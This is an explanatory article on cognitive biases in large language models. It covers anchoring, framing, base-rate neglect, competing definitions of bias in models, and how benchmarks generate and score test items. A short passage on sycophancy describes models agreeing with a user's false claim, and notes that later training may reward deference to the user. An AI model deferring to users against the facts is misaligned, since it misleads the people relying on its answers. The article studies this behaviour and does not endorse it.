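# Cognitive biases in large language models: definition, measurement, internal representation and intervention

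## What are cognitive biases, and what must one know about language models to study them?

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a norm, such as the laws of probability or the rule that two wordings of the same question should get the same answer. Psychologists have catalogued such biases in people since the 1970s. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often shift their answers in ways that look similar. An irrelevant number in the prompt can pull an estimate towards it, and a choice between two policies can flip when the prompt gives the number of deaths instead of survivors. In a model, a cognitive bias is a systematic, reproducible departure of the answers from a stated norm, caused by a feature of the prompt that should not matter. Researchers disagree over which errors count as cognitive biases. They adapted most of their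 tests from experiments that psychologists first ran on people.

### Shortcuts and their errors

The research programme began with the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they argued that people who have to judge a probability or a quantity seldom calculate it. Instead, people use heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually work but fail in predictable ways. Similarly, people judge distance partly by how blurred an object looks. Blur is a fair guide because distant objects tend to look blurred, but in poor visibility it makes things seem farther away than they are. Such errors run in one direction, so averaging over many people does not cancel them as it would cancel random mistakes.

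Anchoring is the pull of an estimate towards a number that came up beforehand. To demonstrate it, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent in the group that started from 10, and 45 per cent in the group that started from 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The anchor can also come from a person's own calculation. In another experiment, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product on a blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and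 Kahneman's explanation is that people start from the number they have, here the product of the first few factors, and adjust too little.

The effect is real in people, but its size depends on the set-up. *Ok Google*, a paper on collecting data through voice assistants, recounts that Many Labs 1, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, reproduced a later anchoring study. In that study, people guessed quantities such as the number of babies born in the United States each day after seeing either 100 or 50,000. A Japanese study, *Conducting Online Behavioral Research Using Crowdsourcing Services in Japan*, put the African question to people online with digits from their own phone numbers as anchors. The anchors were weakly associated with students' answers (standardised coefficient 0.17) but not reliably associated with those of paid online workers (0.06), some of whom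 may have looked the answer up.

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently depending on whether the same outcome is described as a gain or a loss. The standard example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), in which respondents chose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. The first group, of 152 respondents, read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose A. The second group, of 155, read that under Program C 400 people would die, while Program D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain option, C, even though A and C are the same programme, as are B and D. University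 faculty and physicians showed the same reversal.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their model of risky choice. A prospect that yields outcome *x* with probability *p* and outcome *y* with probability *q* has the value

$$w(p)\,v(x) + w(q)\,v(y)$$

where *v* measures gains and losses from a reference point and *w* turns probabilities into decision weights. The function *v* flattens out in both directions. Saving 200 lives is therefore worth more than a third of saving 600, which favours the sure option, and losing 400 lives feels worse than two-thirds of losing 600, which favours the gamble. The wording decides which half of the curve applies.

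### Other biases in the catalogue

Base-rate neglect means ignoring how common something is when judging its probability. In the 1974 paper, participants read personality sketches supposedly taken at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some believed the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others believed the reverse. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the starting odds by the strength of the evidence. A given sketch provides the same evidence in both conditions, so the odds that it describes an engineer should differ between them by a factor of (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4. Participants gave practically the same answers in both. When a sketch contained no useful information, both groups put the probability that it described an engineer at 50 per cent, although participants used the proportions correctly when they had no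 sketch.

The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem of 1983, most people who read a description that made Linda sound like a feminist thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Availability is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. When people heard a list of names in which the women were more famous than the men, they thought the list had more women than men, and they made the opposite error when the men were more famous.

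Six more biases recur in work on language models.

| Bias | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | Seeking out evidence that fits an existing belief, or giving it extra weight | A doctor orders only the tests that could support the first diagnosis |
| Sunk-cost fallacy, or escalation of commitment | Carrying on with a failing course because of what one has already spent on it | A firm finishes a product that it no longer expects to sell |
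| Loss aversion | Giving a loss more weight than an equal gain | Someone turns down an even bet on a coin toss |
| Status quo bias | Preferring an option because it is the current state or the default | An employee keeps a poor pension plan |
| Omission bias | Judging harm through action as worse than equal harm through inaction | A parent refuses a vaccine that is safer than the disease |
| Belief bias | Judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, not by whether it follows | "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" passes as valid |

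The last of these usually concerns syllogisms, which are arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. The syllogism about roses has a true conclusion that does not follow from its premises.

### Fast and slow thinking, and Gigerenzer's objection

Many psychologists explain such errors by distinguishing two kinds of thinking. Evans, in *Dual Process Theories of Thinking and Reasoning*, describes type 1 as fast, automatic and high in capacity, and type 2 as slow, controlled and low in capacity. Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularized the same contrast as System 1 and System 2. In some versions of the theory, both kinds run in parallel. In the version that Evans and Stanovich prefer in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), type 1 supplies a default answer, which stands unless type 2 overrides it. In the roses example, the believable conclusion prompts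 an immediate yes, and people take it back only if they stop to check the form of the argument. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on that paper, objects that a default with optional correction looks much like a single process.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes the more basic criticism that the fault often lies in the norm rather than the person. *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (Gigerenzer, 2018) applies this to the disease problem, which states every outcome of the gamble but not of the sure option. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, so a listener may sensibly infer that at least 200 will live. When experimenters added the missing half (200 saved and 400 not saved), the framing effect disappeared in study after study. Prospect theory doesn't predict this, because the wording still describes gains. Gigerenzer also cites a 2018 review that found no general tendency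 for losses to weigh more than gains.

Other errors become less common when the question changes form. As Gigerenzer recounts in *The rationality wars* (2024), the conjunction fallacy largely goes away when people are asked how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and feminists. Base-rate neglect also largely went away when participants drew the sketches from a real urn and could see that the draw was random. Counts also help doctors interpret medical tests. Only 21 per cent of 160 gynaecologists could work out from conditional probabilities how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. After they were trained to turn the probabilities into counts of patients, 87 per cent could.

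A different view of heuristics underlies these results. *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) defines them as efficient processes that ignore part of the information. Whether this does harm depends on the environment, and Gigerenzer calls a good match between heuristic and environment ecological rationality. The take-the-best heuristic, for example, compares two options on the most predictive cue that distinguishes them and ignores the rest. If the importance of the cues falls off steeply enough, no weighted sum of all the cues can predict better. When data are scarce, a simple rule can even predict better than a flexible method. It may be slightly wrong on average, but it is less likely to fit chance patterns in a small sample.

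Gigerenzer describes himself as a party to the dispute. Kahneman and Tversky rejected the criticism in a 1996 reply and maintained that the flaw was in people's judgement. The criticism does apply to framing, where the choice of words can carry a hint. It applies much less to the wheel of fortune, since a random spin gives no information about Africa. A number in a prompt to a language model is an intermediate case, because users seldom mention numbers for no reason.

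### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a long number usually takes up several. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next one. If token *i* has the score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

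The program then draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. *T* is the sampling temperature, which the user or operator sets. Suppose only the answers A and B are possible and A's score is higher by 1. The model answers A in 73 per cent of runs at a temperature of 1 and in 88 per cent at 0.5. As the temperature approaches 0, it almost always answers A.

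Testing a model only at temperature 0 can misrepresent the size of a bias, because the model always gives its most probable answer. In a choice between A and B, if a change of frame lowers the probability of A from 55 to 45 per cent, every answer flips to B. A larger drop, from 95 to 75 per cent, changes no answers. Researchers with access to the output probabilities can measure both shifts.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each token's position, the model keeps a vector of thousands of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it. Attention heads, small units within the layer, add information copied from earlier positions, and each head has its own learned rule for which positions count. A feed-forward block adds the rest, working on each position separately. After the last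 layer, the model computes the scores for the next token from the vector at the final position. In a standard transformer, an anchor early in the prompt can therefore influence a later estimate only through attention heads.

A model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt, including the contents of the residual stream. They differ with every prompt, whereas the weights, the learned numbers that define the model, stay fixed once training ends. Researchers with access to the weights can record the activations and overwrite them mid-run to see whether the answer changes, with a precision that is not possible in a human brain.

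Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting base model continues any text in a likely way, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Instruction tuning trains the model further on examples of good answers, and often also on people's ratings of its replies, until it follows instructions. A reasoning model has had additional training to write out reasoning before it answers, typically with a reward when the final answer is correct.

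The difference between a reasoning model and one that answers immediately is only loosely like the difference between slow and fast thinking in people. A transformer sends every token through the same layers, whether the question is easy or hard. Written reasoning uses the same mechanism, with more passes through the layers and more text to draw on.

Pretraining is the main reason to expect human-like biases. If people who have just seen a high asking price tend to write down higher valuations, a model that predicts their text well must also predict higher valuations after a high price. It will then have acquired something like anchoring without anyone having intended it. Similarly, if writers say "200 will be saved" when they favour a plan, a model that predicts their text well will learn the connection between that frame and their approval.

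But the expectation can fail. Writers and editors have checked and corrected much of the text, unlike the quick guesses people make in a laboratory. The text also includes textbooks that present the disease problem with the majority's choices and explain the mistake, so a model may repeat either the bias or the correction from memory. Later training can then weaken a tendency from pretraining or strengthen it, for instance by rewarding deference to whatever the user brings up, and experiments are needed to determine how much each stage contributes. Models also have habits with no obvious human origin, such as favouring an option because of the letter that labels it. And a model that gives the typical human wrong answer may have reached it in a quite different way. The student at the blackboard ran out of time after a few multiplications, a limit that a transformer doesn't have in the same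 form.

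## When does a model's error count as a cognitive bias?

Researchers reserve the term "cognitive bias" for errors with a pattern. This excludes errors a language model makes because it lacks a fact, slips in the arithmetic, or happens to sample an unlikely token. Researchers disagree over the standard of comparison, and the same answer can be a bias by one standard but not by another. Some compare the model's answer with a correct one, some with the model's own answer to a neutral version of the question, and some with the answers people give.

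### Departure from a correct answer

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, define a model's cognitive biases as systematic, reproducible deviations from correct answers, in tasks where someone can compute the correct answer. A medical test is a simple case. Suppose that 1 per cent of people have a disease. The test detects it in 90 per cent of those who have it, and wrongly comes out positive in 9 per cent of those who don't. For a person with a positive result, Bayes' rule gives a probability of disease of

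$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.09 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.009}{0.0981} \approx 0.09$$

Out of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive, but so do about 89 of the 990 healthy people, so only 9 of the about 98 positive results are correct. A model that answers 90 per cent is badly wrong. Its error looks like base-rate neglect because it gives the test's detection rate and seems to ignore how rare the disease is.

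However, a single answer of 90 per cent doesn't prove that. A second version of the item, in which 10 per cent of people have the disease, would help, because the correct answer rises to about 53 per cent. If the model still answers 90 per cent, it is ignoring the prevalence. If its answer rises in step with the prevalence but stays too high, the error is in another part of the calculation.

This definition gives clear results, but it can't handle questions of preference. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, one programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other is a gamble that saves 200 on average. Kühberger (2023) points out in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* that standard utility theory allows a person to prefer either option. It rules out only a choice that changes with the wording, which breaks the norm of description invariance. A model that switches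 options when the problem is reworded therefore violates this norm, although neither of its answers is wrong on its own.

Some framing questions have a correct answer. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, give the example of two equally qualified surgeons, one with a mortality rate of 11 per cent and the other with a success rate of 83 per cent. Since 89 per cent of the first surgeon's patients survive, choosing the second is an error.

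Even researchers who adopt the correct-answer definition often don't score answers against a correct one. For many of their judgement items, Huang and colleagues ask the model how likely an imaginary company's project is to fail, which nobody can compute. They ask each question with and without a bias trigger, and count the item as biased if the two answers differ by more than ten percentage points.

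### Sensitivity to a feature that should not matter

Under the control-treatment definition, a bias is a change in the answer caused by a feature that the norm treats as irrelevant. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tests for 30 biases this way. In one anchoring item, a marketing manager has to decide how much to allocate to promoting a new service on social media. The treatment prompt differs from the control only in first asking whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87 per cent. This question gives no reason to choose a different allocation, so a change it causes counts as a bias even though no allocation is correct.

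Comparing the answers to two prompts needs no answer key, and because the prompts differ in one respect, the comparison also points to the cause. It works less well for base-rate neglect, where the answer fails to change when it should. One can fix this by measuring the bias as the gap between the change the norm requires and the actual change. An irrelevant anchor should not change the answer at all, while in the medical example the answer should change from 9 to 53 per cent. The method still cannot detect an error that is the same in every version of a question, such as overestimating the cost of every project by half.

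A mixed approach, used in *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts* (2025), measures how much accuracy falls when a trigger is added to the prompt. This can miss much of the trigger's effect, because an anchor that moves the model from one wrong estimate to another leaves accuracy unchanged, and an anchor near the truth can raise it.

Other tests have neither a control prompt nor a correct answer. Knipper and colleagues classify each answer as biased, unbiased or unrelated, whether or not it is correct. One of their examples offers a choice between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of winning 200 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average (0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 50), and they count the sure option as biased. But someone who needs 100 coins to get home would be sensible to take them. Risk aversion does not violate any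 rule of rational choice, so choosing the sure option shows a preference rather than a bias, unless the preference changes when the same question is reworded.

### Resemblance to the human pattern

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, set a narrower standard. They classified each answer as correct or incorrect and as human-like or not, and counted an answer as showing the bias under study only if it was both incorrect and human-like. They gave each of seven models twelve classic problems, repeating each problem ten times. GPT-3.5 made the typical human error in 22 per cent of its answers and other errors in 44 per cent.

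The Monty Hall problem shows why the second classification can matter. A car is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, the host opens another that hides a goat, and the contestant may then switch, which wins two times out of three. People commonly think that switching makes no difference because two doors remain. The smallest Llama 2 model also concluded that switching made no difference, but after stating that the contestant would lose by staying and win by switching. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi classed this response as neither correct nor human-like, though a researcher who looked only at the conclusion might have recorded a human bias.

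People and models can also differ on questions that have no single correct number. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, described two independent causes of one effect to more than 20 models and compared their probability judgements with those of 48 students. The description gave no base rates, so many probabilities were defensible. But when nobody knows whether the effect has occurred, learning that one cause is present should not change the estimate for the other. People often changed their estimate anyway, while most of the models did not. The models also tended to treat the stated causes as sufficient, whereas people allowed for causes that the description did not mention. Leaving out unmentioned causes departs from the human pattern but is hardly an error, although allowing for them may be wiser outside the laboratory.

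The choice of definition matters most when a model shifts in the opposite direction to people. Suppose a model picks pension plan A half the time when neither plan has a label, but only 20 per cent of the time when the prompt calls A the current plan. People with status quo bias would pick A more often. By the resemblance standard, the model doesn't have the bias. By the control-treatment standard, it has a bias of −30 percentage points, because the label should not have changed its choice. Malberg and colleagues use the second standard and report negative scores for status quo bias, where their models preferred change on average. An employee who asks a model for pension advice can lose as much from an unfounded preference for change as from one for the default. But resemblance is the better standard for someone who wants to use models in place of survey respondents, because a shift in the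 wrong direction would spoil the simulation.

### What "systematic" and "reproducible" require

A systematic effect runs in the same direction across many items. Large shifts without a common direction are not evidence of bias, because a program that picks options at random will also usually give different answers to the control and treatment prompts, often by a lot. Malberg and colleagues included such a program as a baseline. Its signed scores averaged about zero, but their average magnitude was 0.54 out of a maximum of 1, higher than for any of the 20 models.

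Repeating one question many times measures a model's response to that question more precisely, but doesn't show whether the bias extends to other questions. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) drew 50 answers to every question, averaged the shift over all the questions for a given bias, and tested whether that average differed from zero. Another problem is that a model may have memorised the wording of the classic experiments. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) ran the question about African countries in the United Nations as a check but left it out of the overall results, which were based on similar questions about other groups of countries, using several pairs of anchors with 55 points between the two anchors in each pair.

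Huang and colleagues use "reproducible" to mean that the prompts are fixed and the temperature is 0. This makes the experiment repeatable, but gives little evidence of whether the bias would persist if the set-up changed slightly. A more demanding test samples the model repeatedly at a normal temperature, rewords the item and changes the order of the options. Malberg and colleagues reversed the options in a random half of their tests for this reason.

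Rewording a prompt can greatly change a model's answers. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert et al., 2026) tested this by asking models to grade texts and measuring agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Repeated runs with identical instructions had a kappa of 0.89 at a temperature near 0 and 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7. Paraphrasing the instructions, with the temperature near 0, reduced kappa to between 0.26 and 0.69, depending on the task. Human annotators working from the same paraphrases reached 0.80. An effect found with one wording at temperature 0 may therefore not appear with other wordings.

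Psychologists face a milder version of this difficulty. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, note that psychologists assume people's traits are fairly stable, so they mostly attribute inconsistent scores to the test. With a model, the inconsistency may come from the test or from the model's variability, and researchers can't tell which by repeating a single prompt.

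Ignorance should be distinguished from bias because it can also look systematic. A model that learned an outdated population figure will make the same error every time. Since it makes that error with and without an anchor, comparison with the control prompt shows that the anchor didn't cause it. A low bias score also doesn't imply good judgement. The smallest model that Malberg and colleagues tested, with one billion parameters, had a surprisingly low average bias score, but it also failed to choose any option in a third of the test cases.

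### Borderline cases

Huang and colleagues report that three models chose the first option in about 78 per cent of their answers to opinion questions, against 37 per cent expected by chance. They regard this as a by-product of training with no direct human counterpart. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, and *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) include order effects among cognitive biases without that reservation. Tjuatja and colleagues mention that people answering written surveys also favour options near the top of a list. The control-treatment definition clearly covers this tendency, because an option's position has no bearing on its merit, but the correct-answer definition covers it only when one of the options is correct.

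**Sycophancy** is the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion, whether or not it is correct. Whether this deference is a bias depends on what the user is in a position to know. If a user writes that 17 × 24 is 418, the product is still 408, and a model that agrees is biased by either of these two definitions. If a user reports that a car rattles on left turns, the model has reason to defer, because only the user was there.

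**Demographic stereotypes.** One question in the collection that Huang and colleagues use introduces a British friend and a Japanese friend at a gathering and asks which of them is a rude guest. The text doesn't describe either friend's behaviour, so the correct answer is that one can't tell. In a less convincing example from Knipper and colleagues, one of two people is an electrician and the other a therapist; one wears overalls and boots, the other dress trousers and a shirt. Knipper and colleagues count it as biased to pick the smartly dressed person as the therapist, because they consider both people equally likely to be the therapist. But clothes are evidence of a person's job. If half of all electricians and one in a hundred therapists wore overalls, and everyone else wore a shirt, the odds that the person in the shirt was the therapist would be 99 to 1.

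An employer or a lender may have no right to use a group statistic even when it does predict something. The norm then comes from law or ethics instead of probability theory, which is a good reason to study such cases separately from cognitive biases. Researchers disagree on whether to separate them. Knipper and colleagues distinguish social biases from cognitive ones, while Malberg and colleagues include stereotyping among the 30 cognitive biases they study.

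**An anchor that is real evidence.** Suppose a model would value a house at £400,000 and then learns that the asking price is £460,000. If the price is as reliable as the model's own estimate, and the two have independent errors, the best combined estimate is halfway between them:

$$0.5 \times 400{,}000 + 0.5 \times 460{,}000 = 430{,}000$$

A shift to £430,000 would be good reasoning, and ignoring the asking price would be a mistake. Only a shift beyond £430,000 would be anchoring bias. If sellers usually ask too much, the asking price should get less weight. Valencia-Clavijo uses a number from a roulette wheel, which should get no weight, so any shift it causes is easier to interpret.

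### Objections to the label

Many critics object that terms such as "cognitive bias" attribute a mind to a program. Researchers in the field mostly reply that they use them to describe patterns of response. Huang and colleagues state that models have no minds or intentions. Ye and colleagues define a psychological construct in a model as a measurable pattern in its outputs, and make no claim about an underlying mental state.

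This reply works, but it limits what the name implies. If "anchoring" names only a pattern, then applying it to a model doesn't imply that the psychologists' explanation, insufficient adjustment, holds for the model, or that the remedies that help people will work on it. Researchers don't always keep to this limit. Huang and colleagues go on to liken two groups of biases in their models to errors of System 1 and System 2, a comparison that needs evidence about how the models compute their answers.

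A second objection, familiar from the disease problem, is that logically equivalent frames can convey different information, as *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* points out. Gigerenzer (2015), in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, therefore denies that description invariance is a general norm of rationality. He cites an experiment in which participants were given a full glass and an empty one, poured half of the water into the empty glass, and then had to move the "half-empty" glass. Most chose the one that had been full, because speakers use "half-empty" for a glass that has lost water and listeners know this. In another experiment he describes, 80 to 94 per cent of participants chose to describe surgery in terms of survival when fewer patients would survive without the operation. The proportion was smaller when more patients would survive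 without it. A patient who hears "90 per cent survive" may therefore reasonably infer that the operation improves the odds.

The objection is reasonable for many tests of language models. The manager who is asked about allocating more than 87 per cent might well suspect that someone has a high figure in mind. But researchers can remove much of the hint by stating both halves of each outcome, drawing the anchor visibly at random, or telling the model that the wording was chosen by chance. If the model's answer still shifts, the idea that it is making a sensible inference from the wording loses most of its support. Such an inference also misleads the model when the wording is accidental, as when two hospitals use different templates for the same survival figures and a model recommends surgery to the patients of only one.

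Finally, the effect may only reflect ordinary sensitivity to the prompt. Tjuatja and colleagues tested for this with edits that don't change people's answers, such as a mistyped letter or two letters swapped within a word. All nine of their models, which date from 2023, shifted their answers significantly after such edits. Even the model that behaved most like people did so for three of the five biases. A shift in the human direction is therefore weak evidence by itself, and a convincing test has to show that the trigger has a larger effect than a neutral edit of similar size.

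But an effect can be both sensitivity and bias. Subasic and colleagues sorted their paraphrases by six kinds of difference in wording, and no kind consistently improved agreement between models. A researcher can reduce this instability by averaging over many wordings. By contrast, the shifts that Tjuatja and colleagues found after spelling errors did not average to zero across questions. If spelling errors reliably push a model towards one answer, that is also a bias under the control-treatment definition, though not one that psychologists have catalogued.

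## How is a test for bias built and scored?

A test of bias needs many items that share one structure and differ in everything else, because a shift on a single question may come from its wording. Malberg and colleagues use a program to generate 30,000 tests from a pair of human-written templates for each of 30 biases. Other groups write scenarios by hand, or have a language model draft questions that people then check. Scoring formulas also differ, and the same answers can count as strongly biased under one formula and unbiased under another.

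### From template to item

Malberg and colleagues ranked the 188 biases in a chart by how many management publications mention each one. They took the top 30, replacing three they could not test on a language model and two near-duplicates. The selection suits a benchmark about managers, but it leaves out base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy, whose tests have unusually clear correct answers.

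Each template describes a decision and has gaps, each with an instruction for filling it. The anchoring template has one gap for the type of manager and another for a task, which must involve allocating one resource to one purpose and contain no numbers. The treatment template repeats this text and adds the question that contains the anchor.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote 200 scenarios, covering eight manager positions in each of 25 industry groups. In one, a clinical operations manager at a drug company has to decide whether to proceed to Phase 3 trials. The researchers read all the scenarios and regenerated those for the three industry groups that contained an implausible one. GPT-4o then filled the verbal gaps in the templates to suit each scenario, while a random generator supplied values such as the anchor. Where both templates had the same gap, the program used the same text in both,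 so that the two versions differed only in the trigger. Five tests for each combination of the 30 biases and 200 scenarios make 30,000 tests in total.

The model under test answers the control and treatment versions in separate calls, so neither answer can influence the other. It reasons freely before choosing an option, then states only that option in response to a second prompt. The options form a fixed scale of either seven steps or eleven percentages from 0 to 100.

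| Bias | Control version | Treatment version | Pattern that counts as bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | A performance figure in positive terms | The same figure in negative terms | A lower rating in the treatment |
| Escalation of commitment | The model made an earlier decision that now looks wrong | Someone else made it | Less willingness to change its own decision |
| Confirmation bias | The model has not yet decided on a proposal and reads arguments against it | It has already decided | Fewer arguments seem relevant after the decision |
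| Status quo bias | Option A is the current state | Option B is the current state | A preference for whichever option is current |
| Bandwagon effect (following the majority) | The majority supports the opinion labelled A | The two opinions swap labels, and the majority still supports A | Choosing A both times |
| Survivorship bias (looking only at successes) | The share of good and of bad cases with some trait, both between 90 and 95 per cent | Only the share of good cases | The trait seems more important in the treatment |

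To validate the set, Malberg and colleagues read 300 tests, ten for each bias, and found three with flaws that could affect the logic. At that rate, the whole set would contain about 300 flawed tests, though the sample is consistent with anything from roughly 60 to 870. Ten tests per bias are also too few to show that an individual template is sound. If a tenth of the tests for one bias were faulty, a sample of ten would include none of them about a third of the time. For seven biases, the researchers also checked automatically whether the tests followed rules such as the ban on numbers, and at least 96.7 per cent of the tests for each bias passed.

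These checks show that GPT-4o mostly filled the gaps as instructed. They can't show that a template measures the bias it is meant to measure, and some templates are doubtful. For risk compensation, the tendency to behave more riskily when protected, the treatment adds a new regulation that reduces the risk. Greater willingness to take the risk then counts as bias, even though a smaller risk is a good reason to be more willing. For information bias, the habit of seeking information that could not change the decision, the model says how confident it is in a plan in the control and whether it needs more information in the treatment. These are different questions, and it can be reasonable for a manager to be fairly confident and still want to know more.

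The availability test has a similar problem. *CogBias*, by Huang and colleagues, reprints an example in which the model estimates the chance that a new line of eco-friendly cleaning products will succeed. The treatment adds that a competitor recently launched a similar line and gained 25 per cent in market share. A competitor's success is evidence about demand, so some increase in the estimate is reasonable.

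The test for loss aversion has a flaw in its arithmetic. The model chooses between a sure gain of *a* and a gamble with an even chance of winning *λa* or losing *a*. The gamble is worth on average

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda a - \tfrac{1}{2}a = \frac{(\lambda - 1)\,a}{2}$$

Malberg and colleagues require *λ* to be greater than 2 and state that the gamble then has a higher average payoff than the sure amount, but this is true only when *λ* is greater than 3. With *a* = 100 and *λ* = 2.5, the gamble averages 75, so a model that takes the sure 100 has chosen the option with the higher average payoff and no risk.

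### Hand-written and screened questions

Knipper and colleagues worked with psychologists to write 220 scenario templates for eight biases, with 20 to 40 templates per bias. A program fills the placeholders in each template in 25 ways, for instance by changing the trade and the tool in a question about a tool's weight. It then produces every version at five levels of detail, the last of which adds true background information. Each model therefore receives 27,500 prompts at each temperature.

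All 1,000 of Malberg and colleagues' tests for a bias share one pair of templates, so a flaw in those templates affects all of them. Knipper and colleagues induce each bias in at least 20 different situations, so one badly designed situation affects a smaller share of their tests. But the 25 versions of each template differ in little more than nouns and numbers, so their set of 5,500 items is closer to 220 independent ones.

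Knipper and colleagues also let the model answer in its own words. A program finds phrases that closely resemble each answer option and uses the positive and negative words nearby to infer which option the model endorsed. Free-form answers are closer to ordinary use than ratings on a numbered scale, but they are easier to misread. The program could score a reply such as "flying is safer, though driving feels pleasant and relaxed" as endorsing driving.

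*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) introduces SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions that test only for anchoring. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, drafted questions from a few human-written examples. Annotators then kept those that common models could not already answer, and looked up the true values. In the 60 "semantic" questions, the model first says whether a quantity is higher or lower than a given number, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then estimates the quantity in the same conversation. In the 40 "numerical" questions, an irrelevant statement comes just before the question. For example, the model is told that a slot machine stopped on 114, then asked the weight of a pelican in kilograms.

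The numerical questions are the cleaner test because a slot machine gives no information about pelicans, whereas a model could take 2,500 as a hint about the fjords.

### Scores with a direction

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, took 30 items from Malberg and colleagues' set and scored them with

$$s = k\,\frac{\bar{T} - \bar{C}}{n - 1}$$

Here $\bar{T}$ and $\bar{C}$ are the average option numbers in the treatment and control conditions, and *n* is the number of options. The factor *k* is set to 1 or −1 so that a positive score means a shift in the direction of the human bias. Suppose a model's answers on an 11-option scale average 5.2 in the control condition and 6.8 in the treatment condition, and the bias predicts higher answers. The score is (6.8 − 5.2)/10 = 0.16, a shift of 16 per cent of the scale. If the bias predicted lower answers, *k* would be −1 and the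 score would be −0.16.

Kraishan also reports the magnitude |*s*|. A model that scores 0.3 on half the items and −0.3 on the other half has an average signed score of 0 and an average magnitude of 0.3. A model that scores 0.3 on every item has the same average magnitude. The signed score is needed to distinguish the second model, which has a consistent human-like bias, from the first, which wording shifts in both directions. The magnitude is needed to detect the first model's instability, because its positive and negative scores cancel out in the signed average.

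Malberg and colleagues use a different formula for the same kind of answers. In its most common form, with *a* for the single answer to each version, it is

$$m = k\,\frac{a_C - a_T}{\max(a_C,\, a_T)}$$

The formula divides by the larger answer instead of the length of the scale, so shifts of the same size get different scores. A drop from option 8 to option 6 scores 0.25, while a drop from 3 to 1 scores 0.67. A fuller version first measures how far each answer is from a reference point. If the reference point is option 10, the option closest to an anchor of 87 per cent, a move from option 5 to option 7 reduces the distance from 5 to 3 and scores (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4. Kraishan's formula gives 0.2 for the same move, so scores from the two papers are not comparable.

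The two formulas also subtract in opposite orders. Kraishan reports applying the benchmark's *k* as specified. If that means *k* was unchanged, human-like shifts would come out negative wherever the simple form of Malberg and colleagues' formula applies. This would affect how to interpret the reversed biases that Kraishan reports, including framing.

For questions with a numerical answer, psychologists use the anchor index, which compares a group that saw a high anchor with one that saw a low anchor:

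$$\text{anchor index} = \frac{\text{median}_{\text{high}} - \text{median}_{\text{low}}}{\text{anchor}_{\text{high}} - \text{anchor}_{\text{low}}}$$

The index is 0 if the anchors made no difference and 1 if the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. If a model's median estimate is 400 after an anchor of 100 and 1,480 after an anchor of 2,500, the index is 1,080/2,400 = 0.45. Huang, Bie and colleagues put the usual range for people at about 0.4 to 0.6. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, with median estimates of 25 and 45 after anchors of 10 and 65, has a slightly lower index of 20/55 = 0.36.

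On some questions the models' estimates moved away from the anchors, which makes the index negative. Huang, Bie and colleagues took the absolute value of the index before averaging so that negative values would not cancel positive ones. They counted a question as anchored if the two groups of answers differed significantly and the absolute index was above 0.4. A question with an index of −0.45 therefore counts towards anchoring as much as one with 0.45, even though the estimates moved away from the anchors. Keeping the sign and reporting the share of questions with a negative index separately would have avoided this.

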